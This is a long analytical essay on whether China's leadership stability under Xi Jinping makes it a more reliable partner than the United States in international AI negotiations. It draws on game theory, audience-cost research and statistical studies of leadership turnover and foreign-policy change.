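# Does China's leadership stability make it a more consistent partner in AI diplomacy?

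## The claim and how it can be tested

In AI diplomacy, governments negotiate over which AI risks to study together, which military uses to rule out, who may buy advanced chips, and what rules should bind the companies that build the largest models. The United States and China have the strongest AI industries, so most plans for a worldwide agreement depend on both. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI, which Washington calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue. An AI agreement would have to last for years to be worth much, so other governments want to know which of the two would still honour it in five or ten years. Some observers say China would, because it has kept the same leader.

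In November 2012, Xi Jinping became general secretary of the Chinese Communist Party and chairman of the party commission that commands the armed forces. He became state president in March 2013. Most of his power comes from the party posts. The presidency is largely ceremonial, but until 2018 it was the only one of the three posts with a written term limit, two consecutive five-year terms. The National People's Congress, China's legislature, removed that limit on 11 March 2018 by 2,958 votes to 2. Xi began his third term as general secretary in October 2022 and as president in March 2023. Over the same years, the American presidency changed parties three times, passing from Barack Obama to Donald Trump in January 2017, to Joe Biden in January 2021 and back to Trump in January 2025.

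That contrast concerns leadership stability, meaning that the same person or group stays in power. The dispute is about whether policy also stays the same.

### Who makes the claim

The best case for China as a partner rests on timing. An AI agreement requires a government to give something up early, perhaps by opening a laboratory to inspectors or holding back a project, in return for good behaviour by others later. An American president who signs one will leave office within eight years, and the successor may have campaigned against it. A Chinese leader who signs one can expect to carry it out himself, through ministries he commands, with no opposition party waiting to undo it. The argument requires only that a Chinese commitment on AI outlast an American one, not that China be generous or trustworthy in general.

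Chinese officials make a broad version of this claim. On 8 March 2026, the foreign minister, Wang Yi, told reporters that under Xi's "guidance and stewardship" Chinese diplomacy "provides the most-needed stability and certainty to a world in turmoil" (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs transcript, *Foreign Minister Wang Yi Meets the Press*, 2026). A year earlier, he had called certainty "a scarce resource" and promised that China would supply it (ministry summary, *Wang Yi*, 2025). In the 2026 remark, Wang credited the stability to Xi personally, but he was describing diplomacy as a whole, not AI.

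The state newspaper *China Daily* has published a version of the claim specific to AI. In *Conflicting views*, two Russian academics, Khodachek and Leksyutina (2026), contrast a Chinese approach built on "coordination, inclusiveness and long-term stability" with an American one built on strategic consolidation and access for allies. Chinese scholars use similar language. Xue Lan, in a state television interview that Fudan University reproduced, called inclusiveness in AI "China's consistent position". Chen writes in *AI for good, co-creating the future* that China has "consistently advocated" a people-centred approach. Ren (2025) writes in *China's Approach to AI Development and Governance* that China has taken part in international rulemaking "from the very beginning".

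*AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a project by a Chinese research team with Chinese state funding, scored 40 countries on 43 indicators and found that China and the United States had swapped places at the top. It attributed China's rise to "more consistent and stable AI governance policies" and the American fall mainly to a more lenient trend in AI legislation, citing the repeal of Executive Order 14110, Biden's main order on AI safety. But countries score well on this part of the index by having rules, so the United States would have missed the same points if it had never adopted the order. The drop therefore measures how much regulation the country had at the time and is weak evidence of how often it changes course.

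Versions of the claim from outside China are more guarded. Emmie Hine, a researcher at the Yale Digital Ethics Center, writes in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI's Great Power Paradox* that China "has been more consistent in its governance strategy" than the United States, with some experiments at the edges. The magazine article *Who Gets to Write the Rules on AI?* (2026) goes further and describes China as seemingly the "default steward" of the technology. More than a dozen participants in Track II dialogues, the informal meetings where scholars and former officials discuss what their governments will not, told its reporter that China's image as the more responsible AI power had gained ground faster after Trump returned to office. The article is about China's reputation more than its conduct, since it also calls Chinese regulation inadequate on the most extreme risks.

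None of these people makes the whole argument, so it has to be assembled from what each of them says. Wang connects Xi to certainty but does not mention AI. Hine, Khodachek and Leksyutina, and Zeng and colleagues describe Chinese AI policy but base none of their points on how long Xi has served, and none of them shows that China keeps its promises better than other states do.

### Consistency, reliability and predictability

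Much of the disagreement comes from using one word for three different qualities.

*Consistency of position* means that a government says and seeks much the same thing over time. In a 2018 speech Xi said that AI must be safe, reliable and controllable, and Chinese leaders have repeated the formula ever since, as Tom Abram of the French Foundation for Strategic Research points out in ISDP's *Why we should cooperate with China on AI regulation* (2026). But policy can change while the wording stays the same. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* on Xi's July 2026 speech in Shanghai, agrees that "controllability" appears throughout Chinese AI policy, but notes that it may refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology.

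*Reliability* means that a government does what it has agreed to do, even when that puts it at a disadvantage. In November 2024 Xi and Biden affirmed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, a principle that Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University calls "a clear red line" in Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*. Either government could be consistent by repeating that principle at each summit, but to be reliable it would have to keep the decision in human hands even after its own generals had argued that a machine would react faster. Sun lists verification among the obstacles to going further, and it is hard to see how outsiders could tell whether either government was keeping its word.

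*Predictability* is how well outsiders can foresee a change of policy and its direction. The best-known recent claim about China's predictability came from Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, in Beijing in January 2026. Reporters asked him whether China was a more predictable and reliable partner than the United States. According to the German broadcaster DW, he replied that, given how relations had progressed "in recent months", China was "more predictable". Newsday, an American newspaper, found it unclear whether he meant more predictable than Washington or than China used to be. He was talking about trade and visas, not AI. Xi's tenure also cannot by itself explain an improvement in recent months, because Xi was in power through all the bad years of the relationship.

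A state can have any one of these qualities without the others. Obama's successor called New START, the nuclear arms treaty that Obama signed with Russia in 2010, a bad deal, but the United States still kept to its limits under him. Trump's order of January 2025 revoking existing AI policies, which the Emerging Technology Observatory summarises in *Executive Order on Removing Barriers To American Leadership In Artificial Intelligence* (2025), broke with Biden's position but was foreseeable from the Republican platform of the previous summer. China, by contrast, was hard to predict over TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, although it broke no agreement. According to Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, a deal to transfer the platform to American control followed Chinese statements ruling that out, so a foreign government that had relied on those statements would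 have planned wrongly. A government could also be consistent but unreliable if it repeated one principle for a decade and violated it throughout.

### From a leader who stays to a partner who gains

Written out, the claim needs four statements to be true:

1. The same leader stays in power.
2. Because the leader stays, the policy stays.
3. Because the policy stays, the government keeps its promises.
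4. Because it keeps its promises, other countries gain more from dealing with it than from dealing with a government whose leaders change.

The record since 2012 supports the opening statement, but it doesn't show what will happen once Xi has a successor. Critics raise three objections to the rest of the claim, each of which weakens a different part of it.

One objection to the step from leader to policy is that Chinese policy does shift and that the shifts are hidden. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes an AI policy that has cycled between control and growth since 2017, depending on how the leadership thought Chinese technology and the economy were doing. All of those cycles fell within Xi's tenure. Outsiders also see little of the reasoning. Before the Shanghai speech, Arcesati notes, Xi's fullest remarks on AI came at study sessions of the Politburo,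 the party's top leadership body, and foreigners saw only summaries. This secrecy also harms partner countries, because they cannot prepare for changes they cannot see coming. The objection would be much weaker if the cycles affected only domestic regulation while China's commitments abroad stayed the same.

Another objection is that China's leader relies on factions, officials and agencies to turn his wishes into policy. Abram lists several agencies involved in AI. The Cyberspace Administration has issued the most consequential rules, the Ministry of Science and Technology deals with research ethics, the Standardization Administration leads on national standards, and the industry ministry also contributes standards. The State Council, China's cabinet, announced in 2023 that it would draft a general AI law, but China had still not adopted one by July 2026. Xi's staying in power does not keep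 the heads of these bodies in their posts or settle disputes between them. So even if the policy stays the same on paper, a promise made at a summit may stall before the agencies carry it out, which casts doubt on the step from policy to promises. A defender can reply that a leader as strong as Xi is better able than most to make his agencies comply when he cares about the result. That reply depends on whether he cares about AI agreements in particular.

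The charge of opportunism concerns motive. *The Chinese foreign minister's press conference showed Beijing is still reticent* (Chatham House, 2025) describes a China hoping to "fill the vacuum with its own leadership". *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) treats China's AI diplomacy at the United Nations as an offensive. When China launched the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2026, Samm Sacks of the think tank New America called it "a propaganda win" in a void that the United States had created, as quoted in *Who should regulate global AI?* (Ruwitch, 2026). Even if Chinese policy is steady, China may keep its promises only while American absence makes doing so serve its interests, in which case partners gain for as long as the absence lasts. The objection is weaker when the benefit is immediate, because a poor country that receives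 training or a free AI model benefits whatever the donor's reasons. Motive matters for promises that fall due later, after circumstances have changed.

Comparing China with the United States also cannot isolate the effect of a leader's tenure, because the two countries differ in many other ways. At his press conference, Wang cited as proof of Chinese consistency the custom that the foreign minister's first trip of the year goes to Africa, now in its 36th year. That custom predates Xi's rule and has survived two changes of leader, so it is evidence of the habits of a party and a ministry. On the American side, Hine sees "more continuity than often assumed" from one administration to the next, above all in the aim of beating China, and Sun observes that Washington's interest in talking to Beijing about AI outlasted the change from Biden to Trump. If policy can change under the same leader and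 survive a change of leader, then tenure explains less than the claim supposes, though evidence is needed to establish how much less.

### When steadiness is no merit

Even a perfectly consistent government may be a poor partner, because it may be consistently unhelpful. A partner wants a steady commitment to something useful. *Who Gets to Write the Rules on AI?* reports that at the 2024 AI talks in Geneva, American officials came to discuss the dangers of the most advanced systems, and the Chinese side turned the conversation to American export controls. A delegation that did this at every meeting for ten years would be consistent and predictable, but it would not make anyone safer.

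A change of policy may be the right response to new facts, and facts about AI change quickly. Ruwitch reports that the Trump administration came in promising to leave the industry alone but has since begun to vet the most advanced models for cybersecurity risks. A simple count of reversals would hold this against the United States, although it brought American policy closer to what AI safety advocates had been asking for. China's approach has changed too. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, writing in the DigiChina forum, says Chinese decision makers treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant concern while those models lagged, and she finds them more forward-leaning now that the models are near the frontier. She leaves open whether the shift is "strategic or opportunistic", but it would count as inconsistency in either case.

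The reason for a policy change matters. If a government revises its policy because a new AI model can break into banks, its partners can examine that reason and might be persuaded by it too. They have much less to evaluate if the policy changed because another party won an election or a rival withdrew from the talks. In practice, technical and political causes often occur together, and officials have a strong incentive to present political changes as responses to the technology.

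### What each kind of evidence can show

No single body of evidence covers every step of the claim. Theories of how leaders make promises can explain why a long-serving ruler might keep his word or break it, but they cannot establish what Xi has done. Statistical studies can test whether a new leader usually brings a new foreign policy, though they average over many countries and decades, almost all of them before AI was a subject of diplomacy. Official texts are good evidence of consistency of position and almost none of reliability, since a government can repeat a promise it is not keeping. The record of AI talks is direct evidence of reliability, but it is short, and most of what the parties have agreed is too vague or too secret for an outsider to check. Promises on climate, cyberattacks, arms control and trade are a harder test of reliability because there has been more time for keeping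 them to become difficult, but using them assumes that China treats AI like those other fields. Accounts of policymaking inside China can reveal shifts that don't appear in the published texts, although they rely on partial documents and on interviews with people who have their own interests. The timing of Chinese proposals can show whether Beijing tends to move when Washington withdraws, and their reception can show whether other governments see a benefit. Neither can prove a motive, and a country may sign up for the money or the technology without trusting China.

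## What theory says about promises from long-serving leaders

No court or police force can make a government keep an international promise, so theorists ask when a government would keep one out of self-interest. They usually start from the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two governments have each agreed to hold back a dangerous kind of AI project. If both hold back, each gets a payoff R, the reward for cooperating. If only one goes ahead, it gets T, for temptation, which is the highest payoff, and the other gets S, the lowest. If both go ahead, each gets P, which is between S and R. In a single round, both will go ahead, because doing so gives each a higher payoff whatever the other does.

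Two governments may do better over many rounds than in a single one, since each can threaten to stop cooperating for good if the other cheats. McGillivray and Smith, in *Trust and Cooperation Through Agent-specific Punishments*, show that this threat works if both governments are patient enough. Patience here is δ, the weight a government puts on next year's payoff compared with this year's. At δ = 0.9, a payoff of 10 next year is worth 9 now. Cooperation can last if δ is at least (T−R)/(T−P), where T is a government's payoff from cheating while the other cooperates, R is its payoff when both cooperate, and P is its payoff when both cheat.

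### Why a long tenure should help

That condition takes for granted that the partner's policy will last as long as nobody cheats, but a new government may simply drop it. Let q be the chance that the partner's policy survives from one year to the next, and suppose that once it lapses both sides receive P from then on. It is easiest to count what each choice brings in above P. Keeping the agreement brings R−P this year, and the same next year if the partner's policy is still there, and so on:

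(R−P) + δq(R−P) + (δq)²(R−P) + … = (R−P)/(1−δq)

Cheating brings T−P once and nothing afterwards. Keeping the agreement is therefore at least as good when (R−P)/(1−δq) ≥ T−P, which rearranges to:

δq ≥ (T−R)/(T−P)

If T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and δ = 0.9, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5, so q must be at least 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56.

That threshold is low. With these payoffs, it is worth cooperating even with a government whose policy has a 56% chance of surviving each year, and so only about a 10% chance of lasting four years. Steadiness matters more when the gain from cheating is large. McGillivray and Smith point out that a jump in the temptation, even for one year, makes cooperation much harder to sustain. Such jumps are easy to imagine in AI. If a technical breakthrough raised T from 5 to 12 for a single year, q would have to be about 0.91 for cooperation to remain worthwhile.

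A long tenure can help in two ways. A leader who expects to be in office in ten years has reason to give later rewards more weight, because he will collect them himself, and this raises his own δ. His staying may also raise the q that his partners face, since q always describes the other side. Xi's tenure may therefore give Washington more reason to keep an agreement with Beijing, but it cannot raise the q that Beijing faces, which depends on American elections. By this logic, turnover in Washington weakens Xi's own reason to keep a promise to the United States, and he should be more reliable towards governments whose policies last.

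Research on investment treaties offers some support for the view that long-serving leaders make more consistent partners. These treaties restrict a government's freedom to seize foreign assets, which an autocrat may want to do in an emergency. *Cost of Compliance, Autocratic Time Horizon, and Investment Treaty Formation* argues that autocrats who expect to rule for a long time will give up some of that freedom to attract investment, while those with short horizons are likely to infringe on investors' rights. *Cooperative Autocracies* (Arias, Hollyer and Rosendorff 2018) finds that the treaties help autocrats stay in power more than they help democratic leaders. In both papers, the ruler gets investment in return for a credible promise, which is a fair model for an AI agreement about market access or shared infrastructure. The model fits less well for an agreement that limits what a country's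 own laboratories may build, because the reward there is that a rival holds back too.

A long horizon can also make agreements harder to reach. Governments have to settle the terms of an agreement before they can enforce it, and they can usually choose among many versions, each better for one side than the other. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, shows that when governments expect to deal with each other for a long time, agreements become easier to enforce, but each side has more reason to hold out for better terms because it will live with them for longer. A long-serving leader may therefore be better at keeping agreements but slower to sign them. China's insistence on discussing export controls at the 2024 Geneva talks would fit this pattern, though it would also fit a government with little interest in the American agenda.

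The condition also assumes that each side can see the other's policy lapse in time to stop cooperating. If the change is hidden, a government learns of it only when it receives S. If S is 0, the other numbers stay the same, and neither side knows until the end of each year whether the other has cooperated, q has to be about 0.68 instead of 0.56. A secretive partner therefore has to be steadier than an open one for cooperation to be equally worthwhile.

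### Why staying in office is not enough

In the condition above, q is the chance that the *policy* survives, and a leader who answers to nobody can change his policy at any time.

McGillivray and Smith go further and argue that leaders who are easy to remove make more trustworthy partners. In their model, foreign governments refuse to cooperate with a leader who cheated, but resume cooperation once his country replaces him. Citizens then have a reason to remove him, as long as the burden of doing so is no greater than the value of renewed cooperation, which is (R−P)δ/(1−δ), or 18 with the numbers above. A leader who is this easy to remove risks his job by cheating. If holding office is worth V to him each year, he will keep the agreement when δ ≥ (T−R)/(T−R+V). With V = 10, the threshold is about 0.17, compared with 0.5 for a leader who cannot lose his job for cheating.

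Autocrats who cheat stay in power, so the model predicts that bad relations will last until they leave office. McGillivray and Smith give the example of Jordan, which lost its economic ties with the Gulf states after the Gulf War because King Hussein would not enforce sanctions on Iraq. When he died in 1999, the Gulf states quickly offered Jordan money and trade, although his son changed little of substance.

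This result is less useful for China and the United States than it first seems, because it requires both leaders to be removable. If either is not, the original condition applies to both, so American elections add no extra trust to an agreement with Beijing. The model also assumes that everyone within a country ranks the possible outcomes the same way. Polarization breaks that assumption, since a president who abandons his predecessor's AI agreement may be doing what his own voters asked for, in which case they have no reason to punish him.

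Conconi and Sahuguet's *Reelection Incentives and the Sustainability of International Cooperation* also models leaders whose countries outlast their terms. They find that full cooperation can last only if leaders can win another term. That counts against an American president in his final term. It might count in favour of Xi, who faces no term limit, but only if someone could refuse him another term for breaking a promise.

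### Audience costs

In political science, an *audience cost* is the political damage a leader suffers at home for breaking a public threat or promise. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon 1994) models a public crisis in which two leaders decide at each moment whether to attack, back down or escalate. The longer the confrontation goes on, the more backing down damages a leader at home. In the model, the leader with the stronger domestic audience is always less likely to back down. The other side knows this, so it can take that leader's threats more seriously. Fearon expected democracies to have this advantage.

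His model concerns threats. A promise is different because the audience may be glad to see the leader break it. But McGillivray and Smith argue that even citizens who wanted to cheat may remove the leader who did it, to get cooperation back. Such punishments are hard to observe because a leader who expects a severe one will usually avoid the situation altogether.

In 2008 the political scientist Jessica Weeks challenged the idea that only democracies have domestic audiences that can punish a leader for backing down from a threat. She set out three requirements: some group at home must be able and willing to act together against the leader, that group must think that backing down is worse than never having made the threat, and foreigners must be able to see that the leader is vulnerable. Senior officials in a dictatorship can be such an audience. But nobody wants to move against the leader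 alone, so a leader who controls the secret police and top appointments can stop them from acting together. Nikita Khrushchev controlled neither. The Soviet officials who removed him in 1964 first secured the support of the KGB, the secret police, and nearly all of them kept their posts afterwards. Kim Il Sung of North Korea, by contrast, once purged 17 of the 26 members of his Politburo.

Weeks tested the argument on military disputes from 1946 to 1999 by looking at how often the target of a threat or a use of force responded with military action of its own. A low rate suggests that targets believed the threat. After adjusting for military power, geography, alliances and the issue in dispute, she estimated these chances of a military response:

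| Government making the threat | Chance that the target responds militarily |
|---|---|
| Established democracy | about 27% |
| Single-party regime | about 27% |
| Military regime | about 37% |
| New democracy | 44% |
| Personalist regime | 48% |

Other governments took threats from single-party regimes about as seriously as threats from democracies. They gave less weight to threats from personalist regimes and from governments too new for outsiders to judge. The result held when Weeks left out China and other countries with many disputes. But it concerns whether others believed threats of force, and does not show that single-party regimes keep promises about technology.

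Hyde and Saunders (2020), in *Recapturing Regime Type in International Relations*, accept that autocrats and elected leaders can face similar levels of domestic constraint, but they argue that regime type still matters. In their account, a country's institutions set a default level of constraint, usually higher in democracies. Both autocrats and elected leaders can then take on more constraint or find ways around it, but how easy and risky that is depends on the regime.

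Biden's main AI safety order never went through Congress, so Trump could revoke it with a signature. A statute would have been harder to undo. An autocrat can make a commitment harder to abandon, for instance by announcing a target so publicly that missing it would embarrass him before his own officials. Foreign governments would learn more from how a leader has made a particular AI commitment than from whether his country holds elections.

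### A worked comparison

Numbers make it easier to compare the risk that voters will replace a government with the risk that a ruler will change his mind. All the numbers here are invented.

Suppose a democracy holds elections every four years, each with a 50% chance of changing the ruling party, and a new party has an 80% chance of reversing the country's AI commitments. The chance of a reversal is then 0.5 × 0.8, or 40% per term. (Leeds and Mattes, and separately Myrick, have studied statistically how often new leaders change foreign policy.) If a sole ruler has a chance h of reversing his policy in any given year, the chance that he does so at least once in four years is 1−(1−h)⁴.

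| Invented case | Reversal within 4 years | Reversal within 12 years |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy | 40% | 78% |
| Sole ruler, h = 5% | 19% | 46% |
| Sole ruler, h = 12% | 40% | 78% |
| Sole ruler, h = 20% | 59% | 93% |

The ruler is the steadier partner if h is below about 12% a year and the less steady one if h is above that. His partners can't infer which is the case from knowing that he will stay in office.

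The comparison slightly understates the democracy's risk, because a sitting president can also change his mind. If he has a 5% chance of doing so each year, the democracy's risk rises to 51% per term, and the break-even point for the ruler moves to about 16% a year. But partners know when an election is coming, so they can ask for the benefits of an agreement to arrive before it or talk to the opposition in advance. They have no such date to plan around when a ruler might change his mind.

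No ruler lasts forever, so the example also needs a succession. If the steady ruler's h is 5% and his successor has the same 80% chance of reversing policy as a new party in the democracy, the ruler's advantage over the democracy disappears when the chance of a succession is one in three over four years, or about three in four over twelve. Xi is 73, so for an agreement meant to last into the late 2030s, who follows him may matter as much as his own consistency. Jamestown Foundation's *Terminal Authority* describes an emerging crisis over his succession.

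But the 80% may be far too high for China. If a policy is the party's rather than the leader's own, a successor who rose through the party might keep it. Whether this applies to China depends on what kind of regime Xi now leads.

### Party regime or personalist rule?

Xi is now in his third term, but when he was still heir apparent, the political scientist Milan Svolik expected him to serve no more than two and to answer to party institutions, as Fewsmith (2021) recalls in *Balances, Norms and Institutions*. Many scholars at the time saw the party's collective leadership as a settled system.

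Susan Shirk argues in *China in Xi's "New Era"* that personalistic rule has returned, citing Xi's grip on the party and the state, including the military and the police. She suspects that authoritarian regimes swing between one-man and collective rule instead of becoming steadily more institutionalized. Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025) also write in *The Personalist Penalty* that Xi has systematically removed institutional checks, though they add that China's system was always more institutionalized than Russia's. A 2026 article in China Leadership Monitor describes a party in which Xi's faction has prevailed completely and split into smaller groups beneath him, while removals of senior officials have increased.

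China may still count as a party regime because of the organization beneath Xi. Good Authority's *Did Xi Jinping just become China’s strongman?* describes him as working within a well-institutionalized party whose senior officials are loyal to him but rose through its ranks, where competence still counts. The Jamestown Foundation sees personalist dictatorship as a governing principle again, but it also describes a growing body of "Party law" that regulates the party from within. Such rules can help a leader control his subordinates without constraining him, so their growth doesn't settle whether China is still a party regime.

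Fewsmith doubts that there was much to dismantle. He finds that party institutions stayed weak under all four leaders since 1978 and that informal balances of power mattered far more. If he is right, strong rivals restrained earlier leaders more than the party's written rules did, and those rules are a poor guide to how much freedom Xi or a successor will have.

If China is a party regime, senior officials could punish Xi for a damaging reversal of an AI agreement, foreigners could see that they might, and a successor would probably inherit the commitment along with the party. If China is personalist, the commitment lasts only as long as Xi supports it. Blattman and colleagues argue that personalist rulers may have shorter time horizons, which would weaken the main argument for long tenure, and that they tend to hear what their subordinates think they want to hear. A ruler who gets bad news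 late may hold to a failing policy for years and then drop it suddenly.

Judged by Weeks's tests, control of the security services and of appointments, Xi's China now looks closer to personalist rule than to the single-party regimes whose threats other governments believed. Unlike many personalist regimes, it still has a large party apparatus that can carry out a long-term policy and might preserve one after Xi leaves. The end of the presidential term limit in 2018 lowered the risk of turnover, but it may also have raised h by removing one of the few written limits on Xi's power.

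## Statistical studies of leadership change and foreign policy

Political scientists who have studied a century of leadership changes mostly find that new leaders change policy on alliances, UN votes and sanctions more in autocracies than in democracies. This counts against the idea that elections make a country a poor partner. But their studies measure what happens when a new leader takes power, which has not happened in China since 2012.

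*Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change* (Leeds and Mattes, 2022) is the broadest of these studies, covering every country with more than 500,000 people from 1919 to 2018. It tests an old worry that frequent changes of leader and of public opinion make democracies ill-suited to foreign policy. Leeds attributes this view to the French writer Alexis de Tocqueville in Rice University's *Democracies have more consistent foreign policy than nondemocracies*.

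### Counting changes of coalition

A new leader may want the same policies as his predecessor. When George H. W. Bush succeeded Ronald Reagan in 1989, he had the same party and many of the same voters behind him, whereas Trump succeeded Obama in 2017 with a different party and different voters. Leeds and Mattes therefore examine whether a new leader's supporting coalition, the groups whose backing he needs to gain and keep power, differs from his predecessor's.

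Their measure comes from the Change in Source of Leader Support (CHISOLS) dataset, which Mattes, Leeds and Matsumura (2016) introduced with coverage up to 2008. For each country, the researchers identified who really led it, when the leader changed, and which groups' support each leader needed. They counted a handover as a change of coalition if the new leader needed different groups from the predecessor. The yearly count leaves out minor changes and any coalition that lasts 30 days or less, according to QoG's *Number of SOLS changes in the year*, an entry in a University of Gothenburg data collection.

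Leeds and Mattes tested whether foreign policy changes more when the new leader has a different coalition than the previous leader, and whether this effect is weaker in democracies.

Leadership change may affect foreign policy less in democracies, partly because democratic leaders need large coalitions, so successive leaders are more likely to share supporters. Mattes (2023), in *Why U.S. Foreign Policy Is More Consistent Than Is Generally Assumed*, estimates that a leader needs about half the vote in the United States and the support of perhaps 5% of the population in an oligarchy. Military and personalist regimes also depend on small groups. If leaders drew their supporters at random, about half of a new American president's supporters would also have supported the last president, compared with one in twenty for a new ruler in the oligarchy. Real coalitions are not random, and two halves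 of an electorate need not overlap at all. But leaders who need half the vote usually have to compete for the same voters in the middle, which pulls them towards similar policies.

Democratic leaders also face more domestic constraints. Legislatures and courts can block a change in foreign policy, and officials can slow one down. Mattes gives the example of Rodrigo Duterte, who announced as president of the Philippines that he would move the country away from the United States and towards China. Little changed, because the American alliance was so ingrained in how his officials worked. When South Africa's government tried to leave the International Criminal Court, judges ruled that it needed parliament's consent, and the country stayed in.

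Leeds and Mattes chose four areas of foreign policy that differ in how sharply they divide society, how freely a leader can act and whether international law binds the government.

| Area | What counted as a change | How constrained the decision is | What followed a change of coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military alliances | A government ends an alliance | Often needs a legislature's approval; treaties are binding | More change in nondemocracies than in democracies |
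| UN General Assembly votes | Voting pattern shifts from one year to the next | The executive decides alone; votes are not binding | More change in nondemocracies than in democracies |
| Economic sanctions | A government ends sanctions it threatened or imposed | Sometimes needs a legislature; sometimes binding through the UN | Little change overall, but more once the United States is left out |
| Trade | Imports between two countries shift | Binding where a trade agreement exists | Change in both democracies and nondemocracies |

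The sanctions result depends so much on the United States because US sanctions are very stable. With that qualification, the results supported the first hypothesis in all four areas and the second in every area except trade. Mattes points out that trade deals have clear winners and losers and that voters care about them, so a new democratic leader has a reason to change policy and supporters who will notice.

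None of these areas covers AI commitments, and which one is closest depends on the agreement. A treaty that kept AI out of nuclear launch decisions would resemble an alliance, because it would be a binding security promise that a legislature might have to approve. A joint declaration of AI principles is more like a UN vote. Agreements on chip exports or market access are closer to trade, since particular companies and workers gain or lose from them. The results therefore give the least reason for confidence in American promises on chips.

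### Evidence from alliances, votes and trade

The contrast between regimes is clearest for alliances. *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* (Leeds, Mattes and Vogel 2009) studied alliances between pairs of countries from 1919 to 2001 and looked for cases in which a government left before the scheduled end date, which comes close to measuring reliability. Nondemocratic governments were more likely to leave early after a change of coalition, but such a change had no effect in democracies.

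Mattes, Leeds and Carroll (2015), in *Leadership Turnover and Foreign Policy Change*, found that UN voting also shifted after changes of coalition, especially in nondemocracies. Because a government can change its UN votes at any time without breaking a treaty, they are a useful check on whether democracies keep to their alliances only because treaties are hard to leave. The result is relevant to AI because many international commitments in this area are declarations with no legal force.

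*Leader Turnover, Institutions, and Voting at the UN General Assembly* (Smith 2016) examined how closely countries vote with the United States in the General Assembly. New leaders tended to move their countries towards a neutral position, whether the previous government had been friendly or unfriendly to the United States. The shifts were larger in autocracies, where leaders depend on few supporters, but democracies shifted too.

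If each handover in a democracy brings a modest shift, the number of handovers also matters. Suppose, using invented figures, that a handover moves a democracy's votes by 2 points on some scale and an autocracy's by 6. If power changes hands every 8 years in the democracy and every 24 years in the autocracy, the changes in each will total 6 points after 24 years. The autocracy's partners will have had a longer stable period followed by a larger shift. This calculation matters little for alliances, where Leeds and colleagues found no effect from handovers in democracies.

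Researchers disagree more about trade. McGillivray and Smith (2004), in *The Impact of Leadership Turnover on Trading Relations Between States*, tested whether a country's political institutions change the effect of a new leader. Mehrl (2025), in *Arming the new Sheriff in Town*, counts their article among those that found stronger effects in nondemocracies, but Leeds and Mattes did not find this for trade. Rosendorff and Smith (2015) found that a new leader greatly raised the risk of a World Trade Organization dispute in autocracies but not in democracies, where turnover may even have lowered it. Their results may be compatible with those of Leeds and Mattes, who measured imports. A new government can influence imports without breaking any rules, whereas a trade dispute begins when one government accuses another of breaking them.

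Mehrl's own study, which used data on arms orders from 1950 to 2022, found that neither new leaders nor new coalitions consistently reduced orders from existing suppliers, even in highly personalised autocracies. Mehrl used orders rather than deliveries because the previous government may have bought the weapons that arrive just after a handover. Mehrl had expected suppliers to hesitate before selling to a country with an untried leader, above all if that leader had a new coalition and few constraints. A possible explanation for the result is that exporters keep selling to maintain their influence over the buyer. Countries that supply chips or data centres may have the same incentive, in which case a commercial AI relationship could outlast the leaders who began it.

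These results do not show that the gap between democracies and other states is large. With data on nearly every country over many decades, a modest difference can be statistically significant but matter little to a government dealing with one partner.

### Do lasting alliances mean reliable allies?

Many alliances never face a war, so an alliance can last for decades without anyone learning whether its members would honour it. Gartzke and Gleditsch (2004), in *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies*, accept that democracies have more durable alliances but deny that this makes them more reliable allies. Governments choose which friendly relationships to formalise in treaties, and they have most reason to do so when a treaty would add credibility they otherwise lack. Gartzke and Gleditsch argue that democracies are the states "most improved" by formal commitments.

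An autocrat and a neighbour who share an enemy may cooperate for years without signing anything. A democracy in that position might need a treaty to convince the neighbour that its next government will cooperate too, and it would then have good reason to keep the treaty in force. Its formal alliance would last longer, even though its promises were less believable than the autocrat's at first. If this is right, early exits from alliances are a poor guide to how democracies behave when they have made no formal commitment.

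The results on UN voting are a partial answer, since democracies voted more consistently even without a treaty. But a government gives up little by voting the same way for years, so its voting record does not show that it would keep a promise to send troops to defend an ally or to delay a valuable AI system.

Gibler and Nieman argue in *Taking Democratic Differences Seriously* that democracy and peace influence each other, so researchers who treat democracy as a separate cause may credit it with the effects of whatever helped a state become democratic. Their model jointly estimates how states develop and whether they keep their alliances. In that model, democracies are no more reliable than other regimes. Alliances formed during conflicts are especially unreliable whoever signs them, so a partner may learn more from the circumstances of a promise than from the type of government making it.

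Some of America's allies have acted as if its promises were not enough. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Biden pledged to defend every inch of NATO territory. IGCC's *Why Democracies Aren't More Reliable Alliance Partners* points out that Poland still raised its military budget by 60% and asked to host American nuclear weapons. But a country next to a war might well have rearmed even if it trusted Washington, so this is weak evidence that Poland doubted America's promises.

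These objections weaken the evidence for a democratic advantage more than they support an autocratic one. Gibler and Nieman find no difference between regimes. Gartzke and Gleditsch argue that democracies may be less reliable, but they are writing about democracies in general, and their argument does not depend on how long an autocrat has ruled.

### Polarization and the American case

It is less clear whether the older results still describe the United States. The American presidency changed parties eleven times between 1919 and 2018, but Leeds and Mattes's data cover only about two years after the last of those handovers, from Obama to Trump, and end before the handovers of 2021 and 2025. When the book appeared, Leeds suggested that Brexit and the changes of Trump's first term might be exceptions to the historical pattern. Mattes was more worried. She said that if voters split into two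 camps, no median voter is left to pull leaders towards the centre, and a new government may reverse policies simply because the other side made them.

Myrick (2025), in *Polarization and International Politics*, develops this worry into a theory. She starts from three advantages that scholars have attributed to democracies: stable foreign policies, credible signals to adversaries and reliable commitments to allies. All three depend on whether voters, opposition parties, legislatures and courts can hold a leader to account. Myrick argues that polarization weakens that accountability and therefore weakens the advantages.

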